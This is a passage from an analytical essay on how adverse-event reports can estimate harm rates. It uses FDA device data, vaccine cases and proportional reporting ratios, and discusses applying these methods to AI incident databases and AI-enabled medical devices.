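The feasibility objection looks weak for many products, because companies generally know how much they sell. Researchers sometimes get the figures just by asking. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel used in prostate radiotherapy, obtained yearly US sales from the manufacturer. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of small anchors that hold a graft in place inside an artery, found no accurate public figure and instead obtained the manufacturer's estimate that around 7,000 systems had been used.

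These are single products whose makers chose to help. The job would be harder for a company that sells thousands of models through distributors and doesn't know which ones were sold abroad. This difficulty is a reason to accept estimates, and the 1995 form did ask companies to explain their method.

The usefulness objection is more serious. A shipped device may not be used, and how much this matters depends on the type of device.

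For single-use products, the number shipped is an upper limit on the number of uses, unless hospitals clean and reuse them. Suppose a company ships 10,000 staplers, surgeons use 8,000 of them, and the FDA receives 50 reports. Dividing the reports by shipments gives 0.5%, while dividing by uses gives 0.625%. This error is trivial compared with the uncertainty about p, and we know that it makes the rate too low.

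Implants can remain in use for many years, so one year's shipments are the wrong denominator. Suppose a company ships 10,000 implants at the start of every year, doctors implant them all at once, and 1% of the implants in patients fail each year:

| Year | Shipped that year | In patients | Failures | Failures ÷ shipped that year | Failures ÷ in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
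| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 5% | 1% |

Dividing by annual shipments makes a stable product look five times worse after five years. But the FDA could have avoided this mistake by adding up the yearly figures, and the expected life of the device would have helped it to estimate how many were still in use. (The table ignores implants that surgeons remove and patients who die, which would make the number in use smaller.)

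Shipment counts are least useful for measuring the use of reusable machines. One hospital may use a surgical robot 50 times a year and another 400 times, so the number of robots sold doesn't even put a firm upper limit on the number of operations. The critics were largely right about these machines, and a useful denominator has to come from records of procedures.

Even perfect shipment data would not show what share of harms get reported, but rough counts of units shipped can still separate products that differ a lot. If one device has 100 reports from 1,000 units and another has 100 reports from 10 million, their ratios of reports to units differ by a factor of 10,000. Differences in reporting could easily explain a twofold gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

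MAUDE still has no such figures. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, warns that its percentages describe the mix of reported events, not the risk per procedure, because MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures doctors perform.

### What denominators showed about robotic surgery

Researchers can sometimes take a denominator from a source outside the FDA's reports. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues did this for surgical robots in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016). They studied mainly the da Vinci system, in which a surgeon at a console controls instruments inside the patient. They used software to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 and found 10,624 events.

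They took the number of US operations from the manufacturer's annual reports. For 2004 to 2009, they had to get it by measuring graphs in the company's investor presentations. When sources disagreed, they used the higher number, so that any error would make the rates too low.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reports received per year | About 32 times as many in 2013 as in 2006 |
| Operations per year | About 10 times as many in 2013 as in 2006 |
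| All events per 100,000 operations | About 550 a year on average in 2004–2011, about 1,000 in 2013 |
| Injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations | Roughly constant from 2007, averaging 83.4 |

The reports alone show a 32-fold increase. Growth in use accounts for a factor of about ten, and the rate of reported injuries and deaths hardly changed. These figures gave a patient considering robotic surgery in 2013 no reason to think it much more dangerous than in 2007. But total harm almost certainly rose, because there were many more operations.

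The overall event rate rose at the end of the study period, mostly because of malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that changes in reporting may explain a jump in reports of broken instruments. The manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, mostly for broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the media raised concerns about robotic surgery.

Counting operations also changes the comparison between types of surgery. From 2007 to 2013, MAUDE received reports of 94 deaths in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, and 39 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. But the first group had about 1.66 million operations and the second about 75,000, so reported deaths per operation were about nine times as high in the second group. Operations in that group are more complex, so this doesn't mean the robot itself was nine times as dangerous there. In a review of 86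 death reports, reporters attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery.

The flat injury rate reflects a constant rate of harm only if reporting was constant too. Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed that under-reporting of injuries and deaths was low, because the law requires manufacturers to report them. For malfunctions, they found that MAUDE had 0.46 reports per 100 operations, while studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3 malfunctions, more than six times as many.

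Reporting delays are another weakness. The 32-fold figure counts reports by the year they arrived, but the rates use the year the event happened. Of the 1,391 injuries in the study, 938 were reported in 2013 alone. Many of those were probably from earlier operations, as otherwise the injury rate for 2013 would have risen sharply. Reports about operations in 2012 and 2013 may likewise have kept arriving after the study's data ended, in which case the rate wasn't really flat.

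The study may also have missed a large group of injuries. According to KFF Health News, within months of public criticism in 2013, the FDA let the robot's maker file a single report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some from as early as 2004. That is slightly more injuries than the study counted. Homa Alemzadeh told KFF that she hadn't known about the exemption. Some of the 1,400 may already have been in MAUDE individually, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that the robot caused an injury. But if most were genuine and missing, the true injury rate would be about twice the published one, before allowing for injuries that nobody reported.

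### Identifiers, registries and active surveillance

The FDA mainly hopes to get better exposure data by collecting it during ordinary medical care. Part of this plan is the *unique device identifier*, a code on the label that identifies the device. By 2019 the FDA's public database had more than two million device records, according to Shuren. But researchers can count how many patients received a model, and how many came back with problems, only if someone enters the code in the patients' health records or insurance claims.

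A *registry* follows everyone who receives a device, including patients who do well. Those patients are missing from MAUDE. FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* defines a registry as comprehensively covering "the population defined by exposure to particular device(s)".

The Sapien 3, an artificial heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel, shows how far the number of reports can fall below the number of deaths. The FDA required its maker, Edwards Lifesciences, to track every patient in a registry, then let the company report deaths from the registry in summaries. Edwards reported more than 1,800 deaths this way between 2016 and early 2019. KFF Health News found up to 297 deaths in a single filing. Seven filings of that size could cover all 1,800 deaths, so someone counting entries in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device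 reports, could have undercounted the deaths by a factor of more than 200.

Even a correct count of the deaths would not give a rate. MAUDE has a field for the number of events in a summary but none for the number of patients who received the valve, so the public database omits the registry's denominator. A total of 1,800 deaths would be a rate of 9% if 20,000 people had received the valve, but 1.8% if 100,000 had.

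Even the full registry couldn't show how many deaths the valve caused, because people who need a new heart valve are often old and ill. To work that out, researchers also need to know what happened to similar patients without the device, as the Institute of Medicine points out. Registries are better than individual reports for calculating how often something happens, but they tend to have less detail on each death than the FDA wants from an ordinary death report, an FDA spokeswoman told KFF. A good individual report is therefore more useful for working out how something happened.

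Few devices have a registry, so the FDA has also been working since 2012 on a national system for *active surveillance*. The system would use health records and insurance claims to follow large groups of patients and compare their outcomes, whether or not anyone suspects a device. This would supply a denominator, the number of patients followed, and depend much less on people choosing to report.

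Better reporting alone would not produce rates. By 2005, the FDA's MedSun programme had recruited about 350 hospitals and nursing homes and trained their staff to recognise and report device problems. This should raise p, but the Institute of Medicine noted that MedSun would not collect denominators, except possibly in some special studies.

Active surveillance also misses some problems. Insurance claims record treatments and diagnoses, so they can show that patients with a certain implant need repeat surgery unusually often. They are much less likely to show that a stapler jammed and the surgeon closed the wound by hand. If the patient was unharmed, a report to the FDA may be the only record of the malfunction outside the hospital.

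## What can reports show without usage data?

An accurate report about a jammed stapler proves that this model of stapler can jam, and it often describes how. That is useful to anyone who thought the failure impossible or had never considered it. The report can't show how frequently the staplers jam.

Renal denervation is a treatment for high blood pressure in which doctors pass a catheter into the arteries of the kidneys and disable the surrounding nerves. In *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, Gopannagari, Achuta and colleagues (2026) found 33 reports in MAUDE but no reliable public figure for the number of US procedures, so they couldn't calculate a rate. The reports still describe five tears in the wall of an artery, an electrode that came off inside a patient, and four procedures in which staff used an expired catheter, without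 immediate harm to the patients. A hospital can start checking expiry dates without knowing how common the mistake is. Clinical trials are unlikely to reveal mistakes of this kind because their staff are experienced.

Reports can also show the minimum total harm, once someone has removed the duplicates and checked the causes. If police have verified 500 victims of voice-cloning scams, a legislature knows there are at least 500, which may be enough to justify a law.

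Reports also help people decide what to investigate. In drug and device safety, a *signal* is a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not prove what caused the problem or how often it occurs.

### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

In August 1998 the US licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and causes an obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been chance, but the label listed the condition, with a request that doctors report cases.

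The reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a passive system that the FDA runs with the CDC. By early June 1999, VAERS had received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports for all other vaccines combined. By 7 July, the RotaShield count had reached 15.

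CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares the reports with the number of cases to expect if the vaccine were harmless. New York hospitals had recorded 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year before the vaccine existed. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses. The weeks following those doses add up to about 28,800 years of infant life, so:

**Expected cases within a week of a dose = 28,800 × 51 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 15**

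The corresponding number of reports was 11. The expected number covers all cases, but the 11 were only those someone had reported, so the comparison was less reassuring than it first appeared. Leaving chance aside, 11 reports would mean a normal number of cases only if about three-quarters of cases had been reported to VAERS. The CDC knew that reporting was incomplete, so the true number could easily have been well above 15.

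The timing was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill between the third and seventh days after a dose. People are quicker to blame a vaccine for an illness that soon follows it, which could explain a cluster in the first week but not why none of the infants fell ill in the first two days.

The CDC also had early data from a health insurer in northern California and from Minnesota. Both suggested that the rate in the week after a dose was about six times the normal New York rate, but the California figure was based on one case and the Minnesota figure on three. On 16 July the CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. It noted that the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm. The same evidence would have been a weaker reason to stop vaccinating in the middle of an outbreak.

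Larger studies then confirmed the link. One followed 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had received the vaccine, and found that vaccinated infants were 30 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose. Another compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who didn't, and found a likelihood 37 times as high. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

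This case shows that counts can carry information about risk, contrary to the strongest objection to them. But the reports didn't provide the rate, and even comparing their number with the expected number required an estimate of doses from outside VAERS.

Reports continued to arrive after vaccination stopped. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 cases in which the illness began before mid-August, and the CDC had confirmed the diagnosis in 98 of them. A chart of reports by arrival date would therefore appear to show a surge in harm just after vaccination stopped. The announcement most likely prompted doctors to report older cases. If so, publicity made the record more complete but also made the trend misleading.

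### Comparing shares of reports

The CDC could work out an expected number because hospitals had recorded how often intussusception normally occurs. For most device faults, nobody has such a figure or a count of uses. *Disproportionality analysis* works without either by comparing a product's reports with reports on other products.

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports on one device, of which 30 concern overheating, and 5,000 reports on similar devices, of which 100 do:

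| | This device | Similar devices |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating reports | 30 | 100 |
| All reports | 200 | 5,000 |
| Share about overheating | 15% | 2% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

**PRR = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 5,000) = 0.15 ÷ 0.02 = 7.5**

The share of reports that describe overheating is 7.5 times as high for this device as for the others. If this device's share matched the share across all 5,200 reports, we would expect about 5 overheating reports on it instead of 30.

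The method works without usage data because exposure cancels out. In the formula N = E × r × p, doubling the use of a device doubles both its overheating reports and its other reports, so overheating's share of the reports stays the same. The share also stays the same if a brand's fame doubles its reports of every kind.

The ratio still depends on how often the device overheats, how readily people report overheating, and how many other complaints the device gets. A device can therefore have a high PRR and a low harm rate. Suppose people used this device 10 million times and the similar devices 10 million times in total. The device has 3 overheating reports per million uses, and the others have 10. If reporting is equally complete, the device overheats less often per use, and its PRR is high only because it has so few other faults.

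A problem's share of reports is also a very poor guide to how common it is. In *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, fluid around the heart accounts for 15.6% of the reports on the Farapulse catheter. In a registry of 17,642 patients treated with Farapulse, the dangerous form, in which the fluid compresses the heart, occurred in 0.36% of procedures.

Evans, Waller and Davis set three minimum criteria for a signal in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001): at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which guards against chance differences. The overheating example has a chi-squared value of about 128. They applied the criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about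 80, needed further evaluation. These results are reasonable for a first screen but would be very poor for a list of proven dangers.

The European Medicines Agency has built the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) into its drug-safety database for screening. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) advise against using it to compare the safety of drugs. They note that such ratios correlate only weakly to moderately with the relative risks that proper studies find.

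### Two device cases

Pelvic mesh shows that the method can work with few reports. Australia's regulator reviewed the mesh in 2008 and found that the reported complication rate remained low. In November 2017, it withdrew all mesh products for treating prolapse after many women had suffered severe pain and other complications.

In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the Australian reports about pain, then compared pelvic mesh with hernia mesh quarter by quarter. By the end of 2014, 26 of 45 pelvic mesh reports concerned pain, against 4 of 31 for hernia mesh, a PRR of about 4.5. The signal passed their statistical thresholds in the second half of 2014, three years before the withdrawal.

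Kelly and colleagues did this analysis in hindsight. They chose pain because it was frequent in the reports and already known as a complication, and their software sorted the reports using the full set up to 2017. An analyst in 2014 would have had to notice this signal among many others. The timing of the signal also depended on the comparison group, and it became unstable when they compared pelvic mesh with all other medical devices.

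The second case is Varipulse, a catheter for treating irregular heartbeats that the FDA cleared in November 2024. Early in 2025, its manufacturer issued a safety notice after four neurovascular events (strokes and similar problems), and use of the catheter was temporarily paused. The manufacturer linked the added risk to doctors delivering too many pulses, delivering them repeatedly to the same spot, or treating areas outside the veins the device was designed for. Doctors could avoid all three practices without knowing the stroke rate.

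The MAUDE figures are consistent with this. By April 2026, strokes and related events appeared in 162 of 403 Varipulse reports (40%), compared with 438 of 6,512 reports on three rival catheters (6.7%), a PRR of about 6. Some of the excess may be spurious, because the study searched for keywords and could have counted reports that said the patient had *not* had a stroke. The count also includes more than a year of reports made after the notice, when doctors knew what to look for.

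### Publicity and floods of other complaints

Publicity about one harm distorts the PRR, whereas general fame cancels out. Suppose a newspaper reports that the device overheats, and 60 more owners then report past overheating. The device now has 90 overheating reports out of 260, and its PRR rises from 7.5 to 17.3, though it overheats no more often than before.

Researchers call this *notoriety bias*. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. Reports of heart failure with these drugs increased after the possible link attracted attention, although nobody had established that the drugs cause it. The bias can also affect related drugs. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, was withdrawn, reports of severe muscle breakdown increased for other drugs in the same class. The New Zealand antidepressant case shows how large the effect of publicity can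 be.

One check is to calculate the ratio separately before and after the publicity. If it was already high before, the publicity can't be the whole explanation. Cutroneo and colleagues report that more recent studies have found notoriety bias matters less for detecting signals than researchers had thought. I expect that to be less reassuring for a database whose entries come from the news.

A flood of other complaints has the opposite effect, known as *masking*. It can happen in two ways:

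- The device itself attracts unrelated complaints. If 1,800 owners report dead batteries, overheating falls to 30 of 2,000 reports, or 1.5%, and the PRR drops to 0.75.
- A product in the comparison group has the same problem. If a rival device brings in another 1,000 overheating reports, the comparison share rises to 1,100 of 6,000, or 18.3%, and the PRR drops to 0.82.

In both cases the 30 original reports are still there, and the device is just as dangerous. An analyst who suspects masking can remove the flood of other reports and recalculate. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* ran a similar check because one drug, methylphenidate, made up 51.3% of its comparison pool. According to the study, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. AI incident databases are small by comparison, and many of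 their categories have only a few entries, so a low PRR is weak evidence that a product is safe.

### Limits on the risk itself

Reports can sometimes set an upper limit on a harm rate without usage data. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) shows that the chance of getting a given side effect from a drug is no higher than the share of the drug's reports that concern it, under two assumptions. The first is that people have, on average, no more than one bad episode per course of treatment, and the second is that they report this side effect at least as readily as other problems.

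If every patient had exactly one bad episode and reports were a random sample of those episodes, the share of reports about a given side effect would equal the share of patients who get it. If many patients have no bad episode, or if people report serious episodes more often, the share of reports is larger than the share of patients.

Caster and colleagues tested this on Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine that researchers have linked to narcolepsy in children and teenagers. They stopped counting reports in mid-August 2010 to avoid those prompted by the media. The lower limit is the number of narcolepsy reports divided by the number of people vaccinated, so it requires usage data.

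| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Narcolepsy reports | 1 | 6 |
| All reports on the vaccine | 177 | 834 |
| Young people vaccinated | 688,566 | About 1.6 million |
| Lower limit, per million | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Rate found by later studies, per million | 67 | 126 |
| Upper limit, per million | 5,650 | 7,190 |

The limits were correct in both countries, but the upper limit was 57 to 85 times the rate the studies found. It could have ruled out a claim that 1 in 50 vaccinated children would develop narcolepsy, but it couldn't have distinguished a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

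For AI, the upper limit would usually be too high to be useful. The first assumption is safe, because a typical chatbot conversation causes far less than one harm. But if 10% of a chatbot's incidents involved self-harm, we could conclude only that such incidents happen in at most 10% of conversations, which we already knew. The method works better when a database also contains many reports of minor problems, but those rarely make the news.

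### Could these methods work on AI incidents?

There seems to be no published disproportionality analysis of the AIID or AIM. The closest work is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which presents a framework for finding systemic harms, such as discrimination, from individual people's reports about specific systems. The framework excludes catalogues of accidents by design.

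**Consistent categories** are probably the easiest requirement to meet, but AI databases don't currently use the same ones. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository use different data fields, and the AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", such as a dispute over how Adobe trained an image generator. Medical devices have the same problem even after decades of reporting. *Challenges Associated with the Safety Signal Detection Process for Medical Devices* (Pane, Verhamme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 articles and found that codes varied widely and that there was no agreed method for detecting safety signals.

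Software can sort reports into categories after they are filed. For pelvic mesh, it found all 70 reports that clinicians had classified as being about pain, and wrongly added 7 of the other 32. The AIID and AIM contain mostly high-level information, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). That limits the study of causes, but it is often enough to sort incidents into broad categories such as "fraud" or "self-harm".

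**Named systems and versions** are harder to get. Pane and colleagues want every device report to include a unique identifier. An AI report would need to identify the product, the model behind it and the version, because a company can replace the model while keeping the product's name. If a new version doubles the rate of some harm, reports that list only the product won't show which version was involved. Sometimes even the product is unknown, as when the victim of a deepfake scam can't tell which program made the video, which is usually the case.

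A few famous products may already have enough reports to analyze. Cutroneo and colleagues treat 500 reports as a small database for this kind of analysis. The AIID has passed 1,600 incidents, and in an April 2026 paper Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 in AIM, excluding hazards. Suppose 60 of 1,600 incidents involve one chatbot and 6 of those 60 concern self-harm, compared with 31 of the other 1,540. The PRR is about 5, and the result meets all three criteria from 2001. A product with only two incidents can't meet them, however harmful it is.

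That PRR would still mean very little. The other 1,540 incidents include driverless cars and facial recognition, which can't encourage self-harm, so almost any popular chatbot would produce a signal. The right comparison is with other chatbots, just as pelvic mesh needed a comparison with hernia mesh. That comparison group might contain only 100 or 200 incidents, so the result could depend on a few entries.

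Duplicates would distort such small numbers badly. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using software to link each new report to related incidents already in the AIID. But merging reports can make a frequent failure look as if it happened only once.

*Change point analysis* needs no comparison group. It looks for dates when the number of reports on a product shifts, and *Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* applies it to artery implants in Japan. But it lacks the main advantage of the PRR, because growth in use doesn't cancel out. With AI incidents, it would probably flag many changes caused by product launches and news stories along with any real failures.

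The PRR is therefore the more promising tool for AI, mainly because it removes the effect of differences in overall use and fame between products. It would be most trustworthy if journalists favoured the same kinds of harm whichever company was involved, but they may not. Once a lawsuit links a chatbot to a suicide, reporters have a reason to look for more such cases with that chatbot, and the share of its reports that involve self-harm will rise even if its behaviour stays the same. Complaints that users send directly to AI companies would depend less on what reporters are looking for, and a company could match each one to the exact version involved. But as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, outsiders can't analyse incident records that developers keep to themselves.

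## What do the FDA's reports say about AI-enabled medical devices?

MAUDE contains reports on medical devices that use AI, so the FDA already has a record of AI incidents that doesn't depend on news coverage. Manufacturers are legally required to file these reports, and most reports name a product. An AI-enabled device uses software trained on data for part of its work, such as marking a possible tumour on a scan. The FDA authorised the first two in 1995, for cervical cancer screening. By early 2026 its list had at least 1,357 devices, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation.

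### What 943 reports contain

The most detailed study of these reports is *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It linked 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports from the same years. Reporters filed 857 of these (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

Both deaths involved users of Dario, a home blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband had died, and the report later clarified that the death had nothing to do with the device. In February 2019 a man reported the death of his wife, who had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. So the 943 reports contain no death that the reporter attributed to an AI device. An AI error could still have contributed to deaths that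 nobody reported, or that nobody connected with the software.

An injury report about HeartFlow, software that simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries, is harder to classify. In January 2019 a patient got a negative result, later had serious chest pain, and needed urgent care when a scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company traced the mistake to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues think "injury" is the wrong label, but they note that the FDA's rules include user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, so the company may have filed correctly. The label is reasonable for judging whether patients are safe with the product but misleading for counting the algorithm's errors.

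Many reports also lack basic facts, and more often than reports on other devices do:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 65% corrects the paper's figure of 73%. The paper counts 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", which add up to 610 of 943.

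Babic and colleagues' claim about how concentrated the AI reports are doesn't match their own table. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. The table sorts the reports by product code, a three-letter code for a type of device. The top four codes have 319, 275, 101 and 81 reports, which is 776 of 943, or 82%, and it takes twelve codes to pass 98%. Since a code can cover several products, four devices shouldn't have more reports than the top four codes. Until someone explains the difference, there is little reason to believe that AI reports are more concentrated than others.

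The reports are still very concentrated, with 63% under the top two codes, which are for a laboratory system that identifies microbes and for the Dario monitor. Statistics about "AI devices" in MAUDE therefore mostly describe these two products. This concentration may explain some of the missing information, because Dario's customers are ordinary people at home, and the company wrote in some reports that customers hadn't answered its follow-up questions.

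### How many reports involve the AI?

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the same database for reports on 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. They found 489 reports, about half as many as Babic and colleagues, although they searched as late as November 2024. Those reports concerned only 36 of the devices.

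The gap probably comes mostly from how each team matched reports to devices. The standard vocabulary for medical devices has no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026), so researchers have to screen many reports by hand. Language-processing software tested in that paper wasn't accurate enough. The number of reports for AI devices is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, even before accounting for exposure or under-reporting.

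A report on an AI device may also have nothing to do with AI. A scanner with an AI feature can have a loose cable. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and sorted them by whether AI could have played a part:

- In 108 reports (25%), it potentially had.
- In 148 reports (35%), there was too little information to tell.
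- The remaining 173 reports (40%) fell into neither group.

At most 60% of the reports therefore involved an AI problem, and the true share could be far lower. The Reuters journalists found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of these, or about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share isn't a good estimate of AI errors either, because it would include ordinary software bugs but miss a report that only said a monitor "missed an abnormal heartbeat".

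Often only the manufacturer can find out what went wrong. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what happened in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders can't check this from the reports.

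### Many reports, two reports and no reports

The Dario monitor has 275 reports, and the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff follow patients' heart rates and alarms remotely, has two. These counts don't show that Dario is the more dangerous product.

Many of the Dario reports describe mistakes by users. One person used an expired cartridge of test strips, and another realised that he had misused the device. People with diabetes may test their blood several times a day. Even 10,000 customers testing three times a day would produce about 11 million readings a year.

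Both WAVE reports said that the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could kill someone. Suppose, for illustration, that Dario's 275 reports came from 55 million readings and WAVE's two came from 100,000 emergency alerts. That would be 5 reports per million readings and 20 per million alerts. WAVE would then have four times as many reports per use as Dario, and its failures would be worse.

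A careful manufacturer can also have more reports than a careless one. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a post by the consultancy Hardian Health, says that the maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, reported small issues to the FDA more than 90 times and resolved them without a recall. HeartFlow's maker regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. A competitor that never looked for false negatives would have fewer reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that diligence might also explain the many reports about the microbe system and Dario.

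At the other extreme, Hardian Health found no reports or recalls for ten product codes, which cover 244 stand-alone AI products. Babic and colleagues have two reports under one of those codes, for software that flags urgent scans, but two is still remarkably few. A program that is 95% accurate makes about 50 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and radiologists readily say that they have seen such mistakes. Hardian Health concludes that neither manufacturers nor users are reporting them.

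That is probably a large part of the answer, but many of these mistakes may not be reportable. The FDA requires a malfunction report only when a device fails to perform as intended. If a company said from the start that its software would be wrong 5% of the time, it can argue that the software performed as intended even when it made a particular mistake.

### Faults that appear only in groups

Babic and colleagues give an example of a fault that no report on a single patient could show. If a tool tells a doctor that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, this isn't evidence of a malfunction, because an 80% chance of having the disease leaves a 20% chance that the patient doesn't have it.

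Now suppose the tool gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. If the tool were right, about 80 would have it, and the number would rarely fall below 70 by chance. The tool is badly *miscalibrated*, meaning its probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. But if each patient saw a different doctor, no doctor would have a reason to complain.

Getting doctors to report every surprise wouldn't solve this. Suppose one in ten healthy patients leads to a report. The faulty tool gave a wrong impression to 70 healthy people, so it produces about 7 reports. If a perfectly calibrated tool gave 350 patients an 80% chance of disease, 70 of them would be healthy, and it would also produce about 7 reports. To tell the two tools apart, we need to know how many patients got each prediction and how many of them had the disease. Those counts must include the patients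 the tool was right about, whom nobody reports.

Several other faults of AI devices have the same structure:

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the kinds of patients a tool sees. A tool trained mostly on obese younger men may work less well on thin older men, even if diabetes is equally common in both groups.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and their health. The same test result may then mean something different from what it meant in the training data.
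- **Unequal errors** affect some groups more than others. A skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could raise more false alarms for pale patients. A pale patient with a false alarm can't see that darker patients get fewer.

Such problems have occurred in practice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a risk model in the US health system for veterans whose false positives increased over time. They also describe an algorithm that used patients' past spending to measure how much care they needed, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Researchers found both problems by analysing many patients' records together.

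In a study of clinics in Kenya, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite, reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 clinics where a language model advised the staff. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), 67 of which ended up in the final records. The reviewers could calculate this rate because they also looked at visits where nothing went wrong, but it measures bad advice rather than injuries. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the model.

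Some problems never produce a report. If a hospital's triage software is useless, doctors may start ignoring it. They are unlikely to tell the manufacturer that it has malfunctioned, and if they don't, the manufacturer has nothing to report to the FDA.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in their training data and in how customers use the device, along with checks for unstable results. These updates would be much better suited to detecting drift and unequal errors than reports on single patients are. But they would still depend on manufacturers looking for problems they currently have little reason to find.

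### Do recalls give a better measure?

A company recalls a device when it corrects or removes it because of a fault that breaks FDA rules. Recalls may therefore seem like better evidence than unverified reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. They wanted to know whether devices with less clinical evidence behind them were more likely to be recalled:

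| Study of clinical performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but the difference shrinks a lot once the analysis includes other features of the devices. The hazard ratio for devices with missing information is then 1.39, so at any given time such a device was about 39% more likely to be recalled than a similar one with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of a higher risk because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1, which is a low threshold given that their main conclusion depends on it.

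The strongest factor was whether the product included hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of stand-alone software. Hardware can overheat or break, so some of these recalls probably had little to do with AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence that a lack of clinical testing is associated with recalls. Devices without clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.7, but the analysis didn't adjust for whether a device had hardware.

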